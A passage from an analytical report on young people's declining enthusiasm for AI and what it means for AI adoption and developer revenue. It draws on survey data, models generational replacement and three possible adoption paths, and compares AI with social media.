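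The Walton-GSV-Gallup surveys lead to the same conclusion. Excitement fell by 14 points between 2025, when respondents were 13 to 28, and 2026, when they were 14 to 29. Both surveys covered the same birth years, so the fall can't have come from a change of generation. It could have come from everyone being a year older, but that effect is probably too small. Even the nine-point gap over learning is between pupils and adults who are about eight years older on average, or roughly one point for each year of age.

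Events since 2024 are therefore the most likely cause, and they seem to have affected age groups differently. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 while it rose among those under 30. Fear of losing a first job would produce that pattern, since a shortage of entry-level work matters less to a 60-year-old with a pension. People over 65 are slightly more concerned than young adults, but young adults no longer have the ease with AI that set them apart in 2021.

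A period effect can still become a cohort effect if people keep their early impression of AI for life. Pew could test this by asking the question again in 2036 and comparing people aged 28 to 39 with the rest of the population. If that group were still unusually hostile and the new twenty-year-olds were not, the mid-2020s would have had a lasting effect on one generation.

### How fast a new generation could change the market

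Even a lasting difference between generations changes a market slowly, because only a few consumers are replaced each year. In an invented market, 60% of consumers use AI. Each year 2% of consumers die or stop buying, and the same number of young people take their place. If the newcomers' adoption is 10 points lower than that of the people they replace, total adoption changes by:

0.02 × (−10) = −0.2 points a year

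If adoption fell by 0.2 points a year from 60%, it would be 58% after ten years. A developer would struggle to notice such a loss among the effects of new models and new competitors. Yet that rate of decline would lower the value of the hypothetical company in the boycott example by about 6%.

In the United States in 2026, however, AI companies gain users as younger people replace older ones in the market. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. If people entering and leaving the market use it at those respective rates, and 2% of the market is replaced each year, adoption rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year (0.02 × 29). Replacement would cause the loss in the invented market only if adoption among newcomers were as low as 18%. The advantage will shrink over decades as today's middle-aged users grow old.

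People changing their habits can have a much larger and faster effect than younger generations replacing older ones. Pew found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, about eight points a year, though it changed the wording of the question in between. A growing distaste for AI among people of all ages could reverse that growth long before the generation now at school made up most of the market.

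### Three paths for long-run adoption

The surveys are compatible with at least three futures, and a company could earn very different amounts in each, even with the same number of users.

#### Reluctant use

Some young people may dislike AI but use it because their school or employer expects them to. In Gallup's survey, 52% of pupils thought they would need to know how to use AI in further education, up from 47% a year before, and 48% thought they would need it at work. Rogelberg's *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* reports a survey led by the Wharton business school, which found that nearly 80% of Gen Z believed AI was making people lazier, although their own use had risen.

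Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns, told The Verge that everyone in her circle avoided AI except friends in computer science who were "essentially mandated to use it" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*).

Reluctant users can still be profitable. Suppose a university buys access for all 20,000 of its students at $3 each per month, or $60,000 a month. If instead 5% of the students subscribed on their own at $20 a month, the developer would receive $20,000 a month. The contract brings in three times as much, although most of the students did not choose the product and some resent it.

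Such income depends on one buyer, who can bargain over the price and move all 20,000 students to a competitor when the contract ends. The students would have little loyalty to the brand and might not pay for it themselves after graduating. A developer that relied on these contracts would need to spend more on satisfying purchasing departments and less on becoming popular.

#### Selective use

Young people may instead keep AI for the tasks where they find it useful and avoid it elsewhere. Stephanie Marken of Gallup reads the American survey this way, saying Gen Z "isn't rejecting AI outright" but reassessing its role. In Generation Lab's poll, 71% of young adults were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, despite their fears about jobs.

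In the 16-country study, far more people used AI for information than for companionship. Google surveyed more than 6,000 British teenagers and found that two-thirds used AI at least a couple of times a week, while 77% always or often considered whether they could trust what they found online (Rojas, 2026, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*). Google has an interest in presenting teenagers as keen and careful, but the finding agrees with independent surveys in which people use AI without fully trusting it.

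Selective users are hard to keep as subscribers. If ten students pay $20 a month for only two months of exams, the developer receives $400 a year from them instead of $2,400. Selective users may also choose whichever product suits the task. In Generation Lab's poll, 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month, 48% Gemini and 20% Claude, so respondents had used an average of 1.29 of these three chatbots, including those who had used none. This competition keeps prices low unless one product is clearly better.

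Emotional support may be an exception, because people become attached to a particular chatbot and then will not switch to save five dollars. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports a survey by the research institute RAND, in which the share of adolescents and young adults asking chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in November. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, found that some people who use AI as a companion would feel a personal loss if it disappeared.

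The number of companion users depends on the definition. *AI Companion Poll* (2026), from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future centre, screened 4,031 American adults in May 2026 and classed 36% of those aged 18 to 29 as companion users. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 4% of all adults said they used chatbots for companionship. In the 16-country study, almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with only 12% of Poles. Some companies now restrict what minors can do, which limits sales of companion products to the youngest customers.

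#### Lasting rejection

A minority of young people may refuse AI permanently. The strongest evidence is that, among the 19% of Gen Z who never use it, 59% are angry about it and only 2% are hopeful. Better models or lower prices are unlikely to attract people who object to AI itself.

Young office workers also seem reluctant to build AI skills. In a survey of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers by the consultancy Seramount, only 18% of those aged 29 or younger wanted to do so (Lin, 2026). Some 58% of them used AI in their jobs, compared with 60% of baby boomers, 63% of millennials and 67% of Generation X. The two-point gap between the youngest workers and baby boomers is too small to mean much. Lin also reports research suggesting that junior staff are right to fear a stigma around using AI, so their caution may have more to do with their colleagues than with AI itself.

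Distrust of AI has not yet led young people to use it less. Gallup found no significant change between 2025 and 2026 in how often Gen Z used AI, even though their excitement about it fell by more than a third. A generational boycott would probably begin with occasional users quitting, which would raise the share who never use AI. Current evidence suggests that most young Americans use AI selectively, and often reluctantly at school and work.

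If rejection did spread, developers would lose subscriptions that no discount could win back. Average prices might hardly fall, because the remaining customers would be those who value AI most. Developers could lose more from employers, who may hesitate to buy software that new recruits refuse to use. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 workers who use AI, which points to such a conflict. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees, and Gen Z was more sceptical.

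Surveys of use can't distinguish reluctant from selective users, since both would say they use AI every week, but payment records could. If young people who had free access at university began paying for it themselves within a year of leaving, they must have found it useful. If they stopped using it, they had been using it mostly because the university required it.

### Social media as a precedent

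Young people have continued to use social media despite years of warnings, and their own complaints, about its effects on them. In the 16-country study, 72% said they spent time online scrolling through short videos and similar posts, mostly on TikTok and Instagram, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely. The Digital Wellness Lab found in 2025 that American teenagers recognised when their phones interfered with important parts of their lives, and many were trying to manage the problem. The Harris Poll surveyed 522 American children aged 8 to 12 that March and found a strong desire for more time together in person, though phones and screens were already the norm among them.

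This history supports the idea that people can criticise a technology for years and keep using it. But a teenager who leaves a social network loses contact with friends who stay, while a chatbot works just as well if a user's friends stop using it. Distrust should therefore make AI users switch more readily than social network users did, at least from one developer to another.

Social media and AI companies also earn money differently. Advertisers pay for social media, so a company can profit from an hour of scrolling that the user later regrets. Most AI subscriptions depend on customers deciding every month that the product is worth the price, and the developer pays for the computing power used to answer free users. Advertising in chatbots would make the two businesses more alike and make resentful users more valuable to AI companies.

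Work may be the most important difference between AI and social networks. Few people feared that Instagram would take their first job, and no university expected students to master it before graduating. Young people have a stronger reason to resent AI companies than they had to resent social networks, but schools and employers also bring these companies users who might otherwise have stayed away.
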